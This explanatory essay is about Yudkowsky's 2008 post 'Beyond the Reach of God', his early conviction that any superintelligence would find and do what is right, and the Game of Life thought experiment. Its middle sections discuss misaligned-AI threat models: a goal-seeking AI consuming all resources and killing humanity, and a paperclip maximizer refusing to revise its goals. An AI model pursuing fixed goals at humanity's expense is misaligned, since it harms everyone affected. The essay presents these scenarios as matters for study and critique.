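# "Beyond the Reach of God": the argument that nothing guarantees humanity's survival, and what it did to optimism about AI

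## The essay, its author and the belief it attacks

*Beyond the Reach of God* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and human rationality, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 4 October 2008. Yudkowsky argues that neither a god nor any law of physics protects humanity from disaster, including extinction. He was arguing partly against himself, because for years he had assumed that the future would turn out well, and AI with it. He devised the essay's central thought experiment to break this habit. Writers on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of his blog posts, were still linking to the essay in June 2026.

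Yudkowsky was 29 at the time and had never attended college, according to the science journalist John Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to PIRSA, an archive of recorded talks, the institute did research and advocacy on artificial general intelligence (AI with something like the breadth of human ability), self-improving AI and superintelligence. The blog Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, according to its *About* page, and its theme was bringing beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. On his website's page *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky recalls writing there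 daily from August 2007 to May 2009, with around 250,000 page views a month. Regular readers therefore met the essay as part of a long series of posts on self-deception.

The essay belongs to a series of posts in which Yudkowsky examined his own past errors. Rob Bensinger's *Beginnings*, which introduces the last part of the book that collected the posts, presents the series as an illustration of how irrational belief works, using Yudkowsky's intellectual history as the example. On 30 September 2008 Yudkowsky posted *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, about the moment in late 2002 when he saw that the AI he had once proposed to build would have been a catastrophe. *Beyond the Reach of God* followed four days later. *On Doing the Impossible*, *Make an Extraordinary Effort* and *Shut up and do the impossible!* came within the next four days, as the listing on the archive site GreaterWrong (2008)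 shows. This order counts against reading the essay as a call to give up, since Yudkowsky went almost straight on to write about how to attempt very hard things.

### Possible, likely, certain

"Beyond the Reach of God" compares two imagined universes. In the first, God tolerates a good deal of misfortune but steps in before things become too horrible. In the second, each state follows only from the one before it by fixed rules, like a computer program running without intervention. Whatever the rules produce happens, however cruel or senseless, because nothing in them prevents it. Yudkowsky holds that people live in the second universe, and that many who would agree with him still reason about the things they care for most as though they lived in the first.

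The God provides a guarantee, meaning a feature of the world that makes some disaster impossible rather than merely unlikely. Physics provides guarantees too. The Sun has too little mass to explode as a supernova, but its mass has nothing to do with whether an explosion would be bad for anyone. Yudkowsky denies that the badness of an outcome ever makes it impossible. He calls this neutrality, meaning that physical law neither favours nor opposes human welfare. A neutral universe has neither a protector nor an enemy, and the premise does not imply that chance events turn out badly more often than well.

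He chiefly has in mind what writers on the subject call an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Readers easily confuse three claims about such an event: that nothing rules it out, that it is likely, and that it is certain. Someone who fastens a seat belt accepts that nothing rules out a crash on that trip, but few drivers think a crash is likely and none thinks it is certain. Losing a guarantee of survival removes one reason to put the probability of catastrophe at zero, but choosing between one in a million and nine in ten takes separate evidence.

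Yudkowsky argues only that nothing rules the catastrophe out. He writes that people who cannot picture even one lawful universe in which it happens are not "yet ready to argue probabilities", so the essay leaves estimating those probabilities for later. In the comments, Hanson agreed that very bad things can happen for little reason, but he still wanted positive arguments before giving large probabilities to the scenarios that Yudkowsky wanted people to worry about. Yudkowsky answered "fair enough", and added that no amount of argument would move a person who feels that everything is bound to be all right. This exchange is probably the best evidence on how to read the essay, because Yudkowsky concedes in it that the case for any particular worry still has to be made.

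His wording is sometimes stronger than his argument. He writes "Absolutely anything, good or bad, will happen" to restate his previous sentence, that whatever physics implies will happen. Out of context, it sounds like a prediction that every possible horror will happen.

One commenter did argue that annihilation is certain, because any chance of it, however small, is bound to come about given infinite time. This is true if the risk stays constant. At 10 per cent a century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about half of one per cent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Another commenter pointed out that if the risk declines quickly enough, the chance of surviving for ever stays above zero. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, that chance is about 81 per cent, though the same commenter doubted that known physics permits this over infinite time. Over the spans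 that anyone plans for, then, the question is how high the risk is and whether people can reduce it, and the universe's neutrality doesn't settle either question. Towards the end of the essay, Yudkowsky says that humanity might be able to build some protection.

He did later make claims about likelihood. He told Horgan that outcomes from AI are not good by default, though hard work could make them good. A New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with him telling the reporter, at their first meeting, that AI had a 99.5 per cent chance of killing him. Neither claim follows from the 2008 essay, because both need premises about how AI systems work and how people will build them. A reader can accept the whole essay and still reject the 99.5 per cent figure.

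### Providence and its secular relatives

The oldest and most easily recognized form of the belief Yudkowsky attacks is religious: the belief in divine providence, God's guidance and control of everything that occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* (2001), believers hold that God governs creation "as a loving father" and works all things for good. Christians, Jews and Muslims in early modern Europe all believed in providence, according to the encyclopedia article *Providence*, and the doctrine explained worldly events and gave them their moral value.

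The long-standing objection to belief in providence is the problem of evil. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* sets out the classical form, in which the existence of evil seems inconsistent with a God who knows about every evil, has the power to prevent it and is perfectly good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil*, the reply philosophers have discussed most is the free will defence, which holds that God may have good reason to create free beings even though some of them will do wrong. A more modest version of the problem, explained in the same encyclopedia's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, grants that God and evil could coexist but holds that the evil people actually find in the world makes God's existence unlikely.

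Yudkowsky does not join this debate. One commenter took him to be recycling the argument from evil and reminded him that humans abuse their free will. Another answered that the essay's message was to "act as though God won't save you". The second reading fits the text better, because Yudkowsky takes atheism as a premise and doesn't try to prove it. A believer who thinks God would let humanity ruin itself could accept his practical conclusion without giving up any of their faith.

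Yudkowsky draws the God in the essay more from memory than from theology. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and remembers praying for the boy next door. The God of his childhood would not fetch him a lemonade from the refrigerator, and he saw nothing odd in that, since good parents do not do everything a child asks either. But there was a limit to what this God would allow, just as parents who want a self-reliant child will let the child fall over but will not let a car hit their toddler. Commenters complained, with some justification, that Yudkowsky had simplified Judaism and Buddhism, above all in supposing that no religion lets a mind be truly extinguished. The complaint does little harm to his argument, because he needs the limit only as an example of a feeling he wants readers to recognise in themselves, that bad things are allowed to happen only up to a point.

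A person can stop believing in God and still believe that something limits how badly things can go. Yudkowsky's first example is the idea that history follows a plan. He illustrates it in one line with Karl Marx, who he says "surely" believed in a divine plan without believing in God. Marx held that conflict between classes drives history through a series of stages towards communism, so individuals and accidents can alter the details but not the destination. Yudkowsky offers no support for the remark, and Marx fits the example less neatly than he suggests. Near the start of the Communist Manifesto, Marx and Friedrich Engels acknowledge that a class struggle can end in the ruin of both sides. A later commenter offered a better source for the idea, the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who saw the modern confidence that history has a set direction as a theistic belief in secular form.

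The remaining examples concern people who, like Yudkowsky's readers, call themselves rationalists. Some trust positive-sum games, which are dealings that leave everyone better off, as ordinary trade usually does for buyer and seller. They have faith that a world growing richer in this way can never become one where people destroy more than they create. Others trust democracy and feel sure that a modern liberal democracy will never legalise torture. Still others trust technology, believing it has done so much good that no single invention, however unforeseen, could do enough harm to outweigh it.

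All of this is reasonable and has evidence behind it. Yudkowsky objects to people treating these things as sacred. The sign of this, he says, is a feeling that the trusted thing cannot lead to anything really bad, or cannot suffer lasting damage without some silver lining to make up for it. A long record of mutually profitable trade is a good reason to think collapse unlikely, but not to think it impossible. One commenter was hopeful about technology without treating it as sacred. Even a hostile AI, the commenter reckoned, would probably fail to cancel out the good that technology has done, because without technology humanity would die out anyway, after fewer people had lived. That may be wrong, but it is an argument about quantities that better figures could overturn, so Yudkowsky's complaint does not apply to it.

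### How an atheist comes to hold it

Default optimism is a useful name for the attitude behind all these examples: the expectation that things will turn out well, which a person has before looking at the particular case and without evidence from it. An engineer who has checked the loads on a bridge and expects it to stand is an optimist of another kind. (Yudkowsky used "default" in a different sense when he spoke to Horgan. He meant the outcome to expect if nobody makes a special effort.)

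Most atheists would sincerely deny that they believe in a protected universe. Yudkowsky writes that he never held the belief as a statement he could have inspected and rejected. It was more like an expectation of a happy ending that persisted whatever the news. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compares this to the way teenagers think about death. If you ask them whether they are indestructible, they will not invite you to shoot them, yet some leave their seat belts undone because their own death is not quite real to them. Yudkowsky always wore his seat belt, but he could not imagine the future ending in disaster. He suspected AI researchers of a similar blindness. They plainly feared that a rival would publish first or that their venture capital would run out, but they did not seem gripped by the thought that their own mistake might kill six billion people. He admits in the same passage that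 it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking.

This explains why people who lose their religion might keep the expectation. They have given up a proposition, but an expectation they never put into words can survive that change. Yudkowsky says that there are all sorts of clever arguments for why the worst cannot happen, and that they come from a deeper conviction that the worst is not allowed. If he is right, refuting the arguments one at a time will not help much, because anyone who holds the conviction will soon find another. So he asks the reader what exactly would prevent the worst from happening.

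The evidence that many people think this way is thin, consisting of Yudkowsky's account of himself and some readers' comments. One reader wrote under the essay that they had thought all this was familiar, then realised that "deep down" the future had never seemed really at risk. Another, in the 2012 discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Beyond the Reach of God*, reported meeting far too many professed atheists who act and think as if God exists. People who comment on such an essay are hardly a fair sample of unbelievers, and nobody in either thread offered anything like a survey.

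Yudkowsky himself has pointed out a limit of this sort of diagnosis, in response to one aimed at his own views. Horgan had called the Singularity, the hoped-for or dreaded arrival of smarter-than-human AI, an escapist fantasy, and asked why he was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalysing people, and that this never works. The same objection applies to diagnoses of optimists, so someone may have carried a confidence in happy endings from a childhood religion into a view about AI, and the view may still be correct.

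## 1996 to 2003: Yudkowsky's early confidence that AI would turn out well

Yudkowsky had once held and published the belief he attacks. From 1996 he urged people to build a machine smarter than themselves as quickly as they could, and he soon argued that such a machine would work out what is right and then do it. By his own account, he gave up the plan in late 2002. He told the story in a series of blog posts between 17 and 30 September 2008, largely from memory, because he could not bear to reread his old pages. Some of those pages are still online, and they confirm much, but not all, of what he remembered.

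### In a hurry

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his attitude towards technology to *A Step Farther Out*, a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that he read at the age of nine. In it, Pournelle answered predictions from the 1960s and 1970s that resources would run out and mass famine would follow. Yudkowsky came away seeing history as a conflict between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. He became suspicious of anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed that they wanted either applause or regulation. Pournelle also often warned that a space traveller who seals a pressure suit carelessly even once will die, but Yudkowsky recalls that this made little impression on him because it rarely happened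 to the main character in novels.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from September 1998, Yudkowsky described reading a library copy of *True Names*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. When he read Vinge's sentence about a point in history beyond which the world will pass human understanding, he thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He did not get his confidence that AI would turn out well from Vinge, who in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) expected the human era to end and asked whether people could guide events "so that we may survive".

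On 18 November 1996, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky announced a web page called "Staring into the Singularity" to a mailing list. In the announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote that the page was meant to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and that it offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can understand such beings, nobody can know that it would be good to meet them soon.

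The hurry did not come from a forecast either. In 2001 a reader calculated that computer speed would become infinite in March 2004 if it doubled in 18 months and each later doubling took half as long as the one before. The intervals (18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on) add up to three years. In *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that he had meant the doubling as a metaphor, and that in any case it would start only once AI researchers as able as humans were running on the hardware.

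### Why the machine would be good

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, posted on 19 September 2008, Yudkowsky reconstructs his 1997 beliefs and gives in full the argument that was supposed to justify the hurry. The argument has four steps.

1. Nobody knows whether life has meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others.
2. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same and no choice can be a mistake. That possibility makes no difference when comparing plans, so people can act as though life has meaning.
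3. People still disagree about what the meaning is, so the question is probably too hard for them. They need a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human, to answer it.
4. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity is saying either that this would be right, which there is no reason to think, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine can't be wrong.

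The second step relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that building the machine is worth 100 if life has meaning, that not building it is worth 0, and that both are worth 0 if life has none. Building then has an expected value of 99 if the chance of meaning is 99 per cent, and 1 if the chance is 1 per cent. Building is better than not building at any probability above zero, so it seems that nobody has to settle whether life has meaning before starting work.

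Yudkowsky later saw a flaw in his idea of "meaning". He had assumed that being right is the same as being compelling to every possible mind, so any machine that worked out what it should do would have to do it. If no argument has this power, people would still mind being killed, so the outcomes would not all be worth 0. The case he had cancelled out could therefore decide the whole question. If a machine that kills everyone is worth −100 in that case, building now scores 0 at even odds, the same as not building the machine, and scores worse if "meaning" is less likely.

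The fourth step doesn't consider that the machine might also do something wrong because doing right isn't one of its goals. A chess program could learn that its opponent hates losing and still play to win. Philosophers later named the general point orthogonality, the thesis that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

The young Yudkowsky knew the standard objection, usually credited to David Hume, that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. He replied that a similar argument would show that nothing exists, since every cause seems to need an earlier one. Because things do exist, he reasoned, there had to be a way around both arguments. He grouped morality with existence and consciousness as "hard problems" that lay outside human concepts and perhaps needed new physics, which gave him another reason to build a superintelligence. He later came to agree with Hume,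 writing in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that raw cognitive power does not in itself prevent a terrible outcome.

### What he wrote in 1998

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described how an AI would come to have good goals. It might start with some goals that its programmers simply gave it and others that it has reasons for. As it rewrites itself, it re-examines both. The goals without reasons eventually drop out, and nothing brings them back. The reasoned goals survive, because "questions of morality are questions of truth" and truths hold up better than lies as a mind grows more intelligent. He put the chance that this result becomes certain at some point at 85 per cent, and thought the reasoned goals would almost certainly win even if losing remained possible. He rated it "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence might keep arbitrary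 goals, perhaps ones from its makers, and warned that nobody must try to build one that did.

This argument works only if the AI judges its goals by some standard other than those goals. If an AI that wants only to make paperclips asks whether it should stop wanting this, it will notice that stopping would lead to fewer paperclips, which gives it no reason to stop.

The 1998 page supports his later memory on the main point. He gave a moderate probability to life being meaningless but dismissed the possibility because "it cancels out" in decisions about where to put effort. He also considered the idea that God had made the world as a lasting fulfilment of the good, and marked it "not plausible". So he had explicitly rejected the idea of a protected universe while still trusting that a superintelligence would do the right thing.

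But he was less cheerful in 1998 than he later remembered. In 2008 he wrote that he had treated every step towards superintelligence as a pure good without a hint of danger. Yet in 1998 he wrote that if a superintelligence needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead", and he had no idea whether either condition would hold. He also admitted that he had once called superintelligences ethical without knowing what the word meant, and that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for its atoms.

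I think he could write this calmly only because he trusted mainly that a superintelligence would act rightly, not that humanity would survive. If people died, they would die for a sufficient reason. That belief ruled out only a pointless or wrongful end, but in "Beyond the Reach of God" he remembers having believed that human extinction was not allowed at all. Perhaps he remembered his old view as simpler than it was, or perhaps he had acknowledged in writing a danger that he never felt.

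If any superintelligence will find the right goals for itself, careful design achieves nothing and people die during any delay. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalls wanting to build one by whatever method worked, and preferably by all of them at once, in an open-source equivalent of the Manhattan Project. The surviving *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) supports this recollection. In it, he proposed founding an institution to reach the Singularity. He dropped the open-source method in a note he added after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000.

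### Corrections that left the plan alone

Yudkowsky's confidence first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said that defending against nanotech weapons would be easy, and talked of unbreakable diamond walls. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear bomb and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. While winning this argument, he noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He even suspected that he had flinched from the thought of extinction. He then decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, so he kept his existing plan to develop AI as fast as possible.

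In 2000, a smaller doubt did more to weaken Yudkowsky's confidence. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. By his own argument, he could easily reply that if nothing is right, then respecting their wishes isn't right either. That didn't satisfy him, because people with such wishes would have a motive to support a rival project, and he hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who had funded the new institute and would presumably prefer to stay alive. Yudkowsky felt he owed it to Atkins not to take his money for something Atkins would regret.

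So he began to work out how to build a fallback morality into a machine. He called the project Friendly AI, his term for a very capable AI designed to have goals that are good for people. For the first time, he had to describe a morality in terms a program could use, without leaving the hard part for the machine to discover.

Even in 2001, Yudkowsky regarded Friendly AI as insurance against the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. He now admitted a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20 per cent chance, but the institute still planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money. When he thought about the new danger, he went back over his old arguments that governments cannot ban or control technology. He believes that one large admission would have forced him to reconsider everything, but that a series of small ones let him find a new reason for the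 same plan each time. His explanation is persuasive, but his mistake was keeping the same plan as his estimate rose, rather than changing the estimate gradually. Even a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is a strong reason to stop and check.

### The insight of 2002

Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science-fiction story he never finished finally showed him the argument was wrong. In 2002 he had been contrasting human intelligence, which plans ahead, with natural selection, which produces complicated designs without foresight. His story's plot depended on an imaginary physical effect that does no thinking but brings about a chosen outcome by constraining the events that lead up to it. He now had three very different things that steer events towards a narrow set of results, and he called what they have in common an optimization process.

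The word "goal" had let Yudkowsky picture a mind that wonders whether its goals are worthy. The effect in his story could not wonder about anything, and he now pictured an AI in the same mechanical way. Such an AI takes in information, predicts the result of each available action, and acts to get the outcomes ranked highest by what he called its utility function. With a different ranking, the same machinery would pursue different outcomes, and no part of it would check whether the ranking was good.

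In 1998 he had written that a superintelligence that found all goals worthless would become inactive. When he re-examined his old design, he concluded that it would instead have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He does not spell out the reasoning, but presumably a machine that gathers resources while it looks for the right goal will keep gathering them forever if no such goal exists. Humanity would have died for nothing, an outcome his argument had seemed to rule out.

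The date of this change is uncertain. Yudkowsky says that he is unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One commenter placed the change about a year earlier, and recalled being relieved when his long text on Friendly AI appeared in late 2000 or early 2001. That commenter may have been thinking of his decision to work on the problem at all, which came before he abandoned the old plan. Another quoted him writing on 9 December 2002 that "Moore's Law goes on ticking", which still sounds urgent. The new idea was certainly in place by May 2004, because Yudkowsky (2004) remarks in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than AI.

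Yudkowsky decided to stop and say that he was not ready to write code. This was hard because, by his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, people in the field respect a working program or a start-up and have no category for someone who is still trying to understand the problem. He concluded that the only rule that could have saved him in his earlier ignorance was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

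### The error under the errors

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky calls the root of his folly "a disbelief in the Future's vulnerability". At first he thought that only individual lives were at risk. After the nanotechnology debate he granted that humanity could die out, but he still believed that if it survived until the Singularity, the Singularity would be too smart to go wrong. After 2000 he granted that someone had to make the AI friendly, but he did not feel that the attempt could fail. His confidence did not weaken as he gave up these reasons for it, which suggests that it had not depended on them. In his view, the default optimism came first and the arguments after it, so correcting the arguments one at a time had not removed the optimism.

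Yudkowsky's September posts contain other explanations that would produce much the same history. He did not want to lose status by admitting that he could not start coding, and he was attached to positions he had defended in public. He also examined arguments against his view far more strictly than arguments for it, and he thinks he would have found the flaw in 1997 if he had treated his own case as he treated other people's. He adds that his love of technology could not have led him astray if his standards had been higher. These explanations are compatible with his diagnosis, since optimism could have led him to the conclusion and low standards could have kept him from rejecting it. But his claim that optimism was the root is a judgement about his own mind, made some six years after the event.

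Yudkowsky says he invented his thought experiment, which pictures a universe without a protector, after realising that optimism had misled him. He had found the flaw in his AI design by forming a more exact idea of what an AI does, after about two years of trying to specify a morality for one. The thought experiment therefore looks more like a way to avoid slipping back into that optimism. Readers who hope it will correct their views about AI by itself are hoping for more than it did for him.

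### One man's case

Some readers of the memoir had come to the subject differently. Under "Raised in Technophilia", Brian Jaress, a reader of about Yudkowsky's age, wrote that he had heard a lot about particular technologies, some good and some bad, before he ever thought about judging technology as a whole. When he did, it seemed clear to him that technology was good on the whole, but that this did not make every specific technology good. He had grown up after a time when people thought a nuclear war might well kill them, and someone once told him they had started saving for retirement when the Berlin Wall fell. Another reader recalled learning about global warming at school and concluding that everyone might die, while classmates who had heard the same lessons seemed to assume that things would necessarily turn out all right.

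Among people who build AI, Ben Goertzel comes closest to the young Yudkowsky. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, Goertzel says the idea of a great intelligence with stupid goals feels "out of harmony with the Cosmos". He offers this as an intuition, not a proof. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts the danger without sharing that intuition. When Yudkowsky asked which premise of the case for AI risk he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", so his doubts must have had another basis.

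The story can also count against Yudkowsky. A reader of "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" asked how far such large past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a related question about how much weight his forecasts deserve given his record, although its author later wrote that the overall claim about deference needed to be either defended more fully or dropped. Someone who was confidently wrong for six years could be confidently wrong again in the opposite direction, but neither Yudkowsky's earlier mistake nor his correction of it shows whether he is right now.

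Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers fear their rivals more than their own mistakes, but that does not refute the argument for speed. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made a version of it in the comments on "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". He expected a complete solution to Friendly AI to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on the solution first would probably not build that AI first. His case rests on the fear that somebody else will build a bad superintelligence, so it does not require anyone to believe that a superintelligence will be good. Another commenter answered that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good.

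## October 2008: a universe with rules and no protector

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky imagines a universe that could not have a protector, to find out which of his expectations still rely on one. He starts with the God he believed in as a child, then describes a universe where even that God could not help anyone, and asks whether it resembles our own.

### A God who would step in

Yudkowsky doesn't say how terrible something must be before this God stops it, and remarks that even a child can imagine arguing about the limit. But his argument requires a limit, because a God who never acts, however bad things get, leaves the world exactly as it would be without him. Yudkowsky regards the idea of such a God as an attempt to protect the belief from evidence. His own example of something past the limit is the complete annihilation of a mind.

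A commenter called Abe asked why a being who can create minds at will would care about losing one, and suspected Yudkowsky of giving God the feelings of a modern Westerner. Another commenter doubted that a universe with a God in it is safe at all, because an all-powerful being who grew bored could end everything at once, while a human villain has to build weapons first, which gives other people time to prepare. Both objections hold for gods in general. But a powerful God who wasn't good would guarantee nothing, so Yudkowsky stipulates one who is "benevolent as you understand goodness".

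This God's protection would extend to a universe simulated on a computer. Suppose a programmer writes a simulation in which a conscious being suffers endlessly for no reason. The computer is a physical object, so God can change the state of its transistors and spare the victim.

But suppose the programmer builds nothing and only asks what follows from this starting state and these rules. The answer is a mathematical fact, and God can no more change it than he can make seven an even number. Yudkowsky does not remember believing, even as a young child, that God could do the logically impossible. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that God could not. René Descartes disagreed, holding that God had freely created the truths of mathematics, and anyone who agrees with Descartes can reject the thought experiment at this step.

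### Two cells, three cells, four cells

For an example of a universe that runs on rules alone, Yudkowsky uses the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970. Nobody plays it in the usual sense. It consists of an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Someone chooses which cells are live at the start, and the rules settle everything after that. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the cells change together, one step at a time:

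- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

In a row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come to life, and the row becomes a column. At the next step the same rules turn the column back into a row, and the pattern keeps switching between the two for ever.

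If any one of the three cells is missing, no cells are alive after the first step. The remaining two have one live neighbour each if they are side by side and none if there is a gap between them, so both die. No new cell can appear, because that takes three live neighbours and only two cells are alive.

The pattern below shows the start and the first two steps when a fourth cell is added to one end of the row instead. Each # is a live cell.

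```
. . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . . . . .      . . # # . .      . . # # . .
. # # # # .      . . # # . .      . # . . # .
. . . . . .      . . # # . .      . . # # . .
```

Enthusiasts call the final six-cell shape a beehive. Each of its live cells has exactly two live neighbours, and no dead cell near it has exactly three, so it never changes again.

One cell more or less thus determines whether the universe ends up empty, flickers endlessly or contains a permanent structure. None of the rules takes this into account, because they apply only to a cell and its eight neighbours. The last live cell anywhere therefore dies under the same conditions as any other.

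Larger patterns are much harder to predict. The R-pentomino, which starts with five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down with 116. A seven-cell pattern called the acorn takes 5,206 steps and ends with 633. A long run of activity doesn't protect a pattern from dying out. Another seven-cell pattern, called diehard, lasts for 130 steps before every cell is dead.

Yudkowsky gets the rules slightly wrong when he writes that cells with three living neighbours "stay alive", which leaves out the birth of new cells. Taken literally, his version would kill the row of three in two steps, and no pattern could grow. The later edited text of *Beyond the Reach of God* still contains the slip. The slip doesn't affect his argument, which depends on the rules containing nothing about anyone's welfare, as is true of both versions.

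The example also shows why asking a mathematical question differs from running a program. Suppose someone runs Life on a computer from two adjacent live cells, and a kindly God switches on a third in line with them before the first step. The three cells on the screen will flicker for ever. But God has only changed the pattern the computer starts from, and the answer to the mathematical question of what follows from two cells is still an empty grid.

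### A world where nothing forbids horror

The cells in Conway's Game of Life feel nothing, so Yudkowsky needs a version of the game that contains someone who can feel. He relies on the game being Turing-complete, meaning that with the right starting pattern it can carry out any computation a computer can.

A five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Conway had guessed that no pattern could grow without limit, but within months a team led by the programmer Bill Gosper found one that produces a new glider every thirty steps. A stream of gliders can carry a message, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. If two gliders collide in the right way, both vanish. So if a steady stream crosses the path of a message, the stream's gliders get through only where the message has gaps, which turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. Computers work by combining many simple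 operations of this kind, and people have built working computers inside Life.

Yudkowsky infers that some enormous starting pattern would contain conscious beings, though they might be rather fragile, and he considers what their lives would be like. Conscious animals without hands to improve their condition might be prey for conscious wolves that never thought they were doing wrong. People would fall ill because viruses had happened to evolve too, and they would learn nothing from the illness. A conqueror like Genghis Khan could murder a million people and live more happily than most. His victims might call on a God for help, but they would survive only if the cells happened to hold the right pattern of 0s and 1s.

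The rules also allow happy lives, but Yudkowsky describes the horrors because a loving God would have prevented them. After listing them, he asks whether this world is "starting to sound familiar," suggesting that it resembles ours.

He wants readers to keep both universes in mind and notice which one a given expectation belongs to. For example, someone might expect a new disease to fade away before it kills too many people. In the universe with a God, that expectation is justified because God would not let the disease go further. In the what-if universe, they have to explain what would stop it, such as how it spreads, how soon its victims become too ill to pass it on, or how many people are already immune. If they can, the expectation may be sound, but if they only feel that it could not get that bad, they are reasoning as if they lived in the universe with a God.

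### Can a grid of cells contain a mind?

A commenter, Chad, quoted the claim that one could build a sentient being in Conway's Game of Life and asked, "Bit of a leap in logic here, no?" Another commenter, Gwern, told him that if he seriously doubted it, he was in the wrong place. Chad replied that he was sympathetic to the idea, but that it was far from proven and wouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already accept it.

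Chad was right that the argument has a gap. Getting from "Life can run any computation" to "Life could contain a conscious being" takes two more claims. The first is that a computation can reproduce everything that matters in how a brain works. The second is that whatever carries out that computation would have experiences. A later commenter named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as very bright people who were not convinced. Penrose denies the first claim because he thinks human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce. Searle denies the second. He argues that a computer might simulate a brain in every detail without thinking, just as it can simulate a storm without making anyone wet.

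One commenter defended the claim about computation by challenging doubters to name a physical phenomenon that a computer could not represent. Someone later offered *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, a 2015 paper in Nature about an energy difference in materials that no general procedure can determine. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because a universe can be computable at every step even if no general method can predict its long-term future. In the Game of Life, for example, the next step can be worked out by hand, but no general method can tell whether a given starting pattern will ever die out.

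The claim about experience is harder to settle. Its defenders argue that a perfect simulation of a person would talk about its pains for the same reasons people do, and that supposing it felt nothing would be absurd. Many philosophers find this persuasive, but nobody has proved it.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment doesn't depend on the grid. He could use the actual laws of physics as the rules and the actual state of the world at some past moment as the starting point. If minds are physical, the resulting universe contains them.

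One commenter raised another objection, that if God existed, consciousness would depend on an immaterial soul. Simulated beings would then have no souls and could not suffer, so God would have no reason to interfere with the program. Another commenter replied that an omnipotent God could give them souls. A simpler answer is to ask what would happen in a world of bodies and souls if God made it and then left it alone. If souls have free will, that question has many possible answers instead of one, and some are horrible.

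The mathematical framing also led some readers to ask what sort of existence the victims have, and whether anyone suffers if nobody runs the program. One reader suggested that everyone already lives in a world of pure mathematics. Yudkowsky said he had considered this, but that it doesn't explain why mathematics exists, or why people find themselves in such an orderly universe when a disordered one seems more likely. Another reader pointed out that if mathematical existence is all there is, some beings really are beyond the reach of God, because even he can't change mathematics. The thought experiment doesn't depend on this theory, because it requires only a clear description of a world with nobody in charge, just as a novel can describe a murder that never happened.

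### Could fairness emerge from the rules?

Yudkowsky sets out the rules of Conway's Game of Life and remarks that nothing in them prevents innocent people from being tortured. The commenter vilhelm s agreed with the essay's general sentiment but thought this argument failed. The commenter argued that a conscious being in Life would need terabytes of starting state, which would encode complicated rules for processing information and drawing inferences. Those higher-level rules would determine whether the world was fair, and they could run equally well on any other universal computer, so the commenter considered the rules of Life irrelevant.

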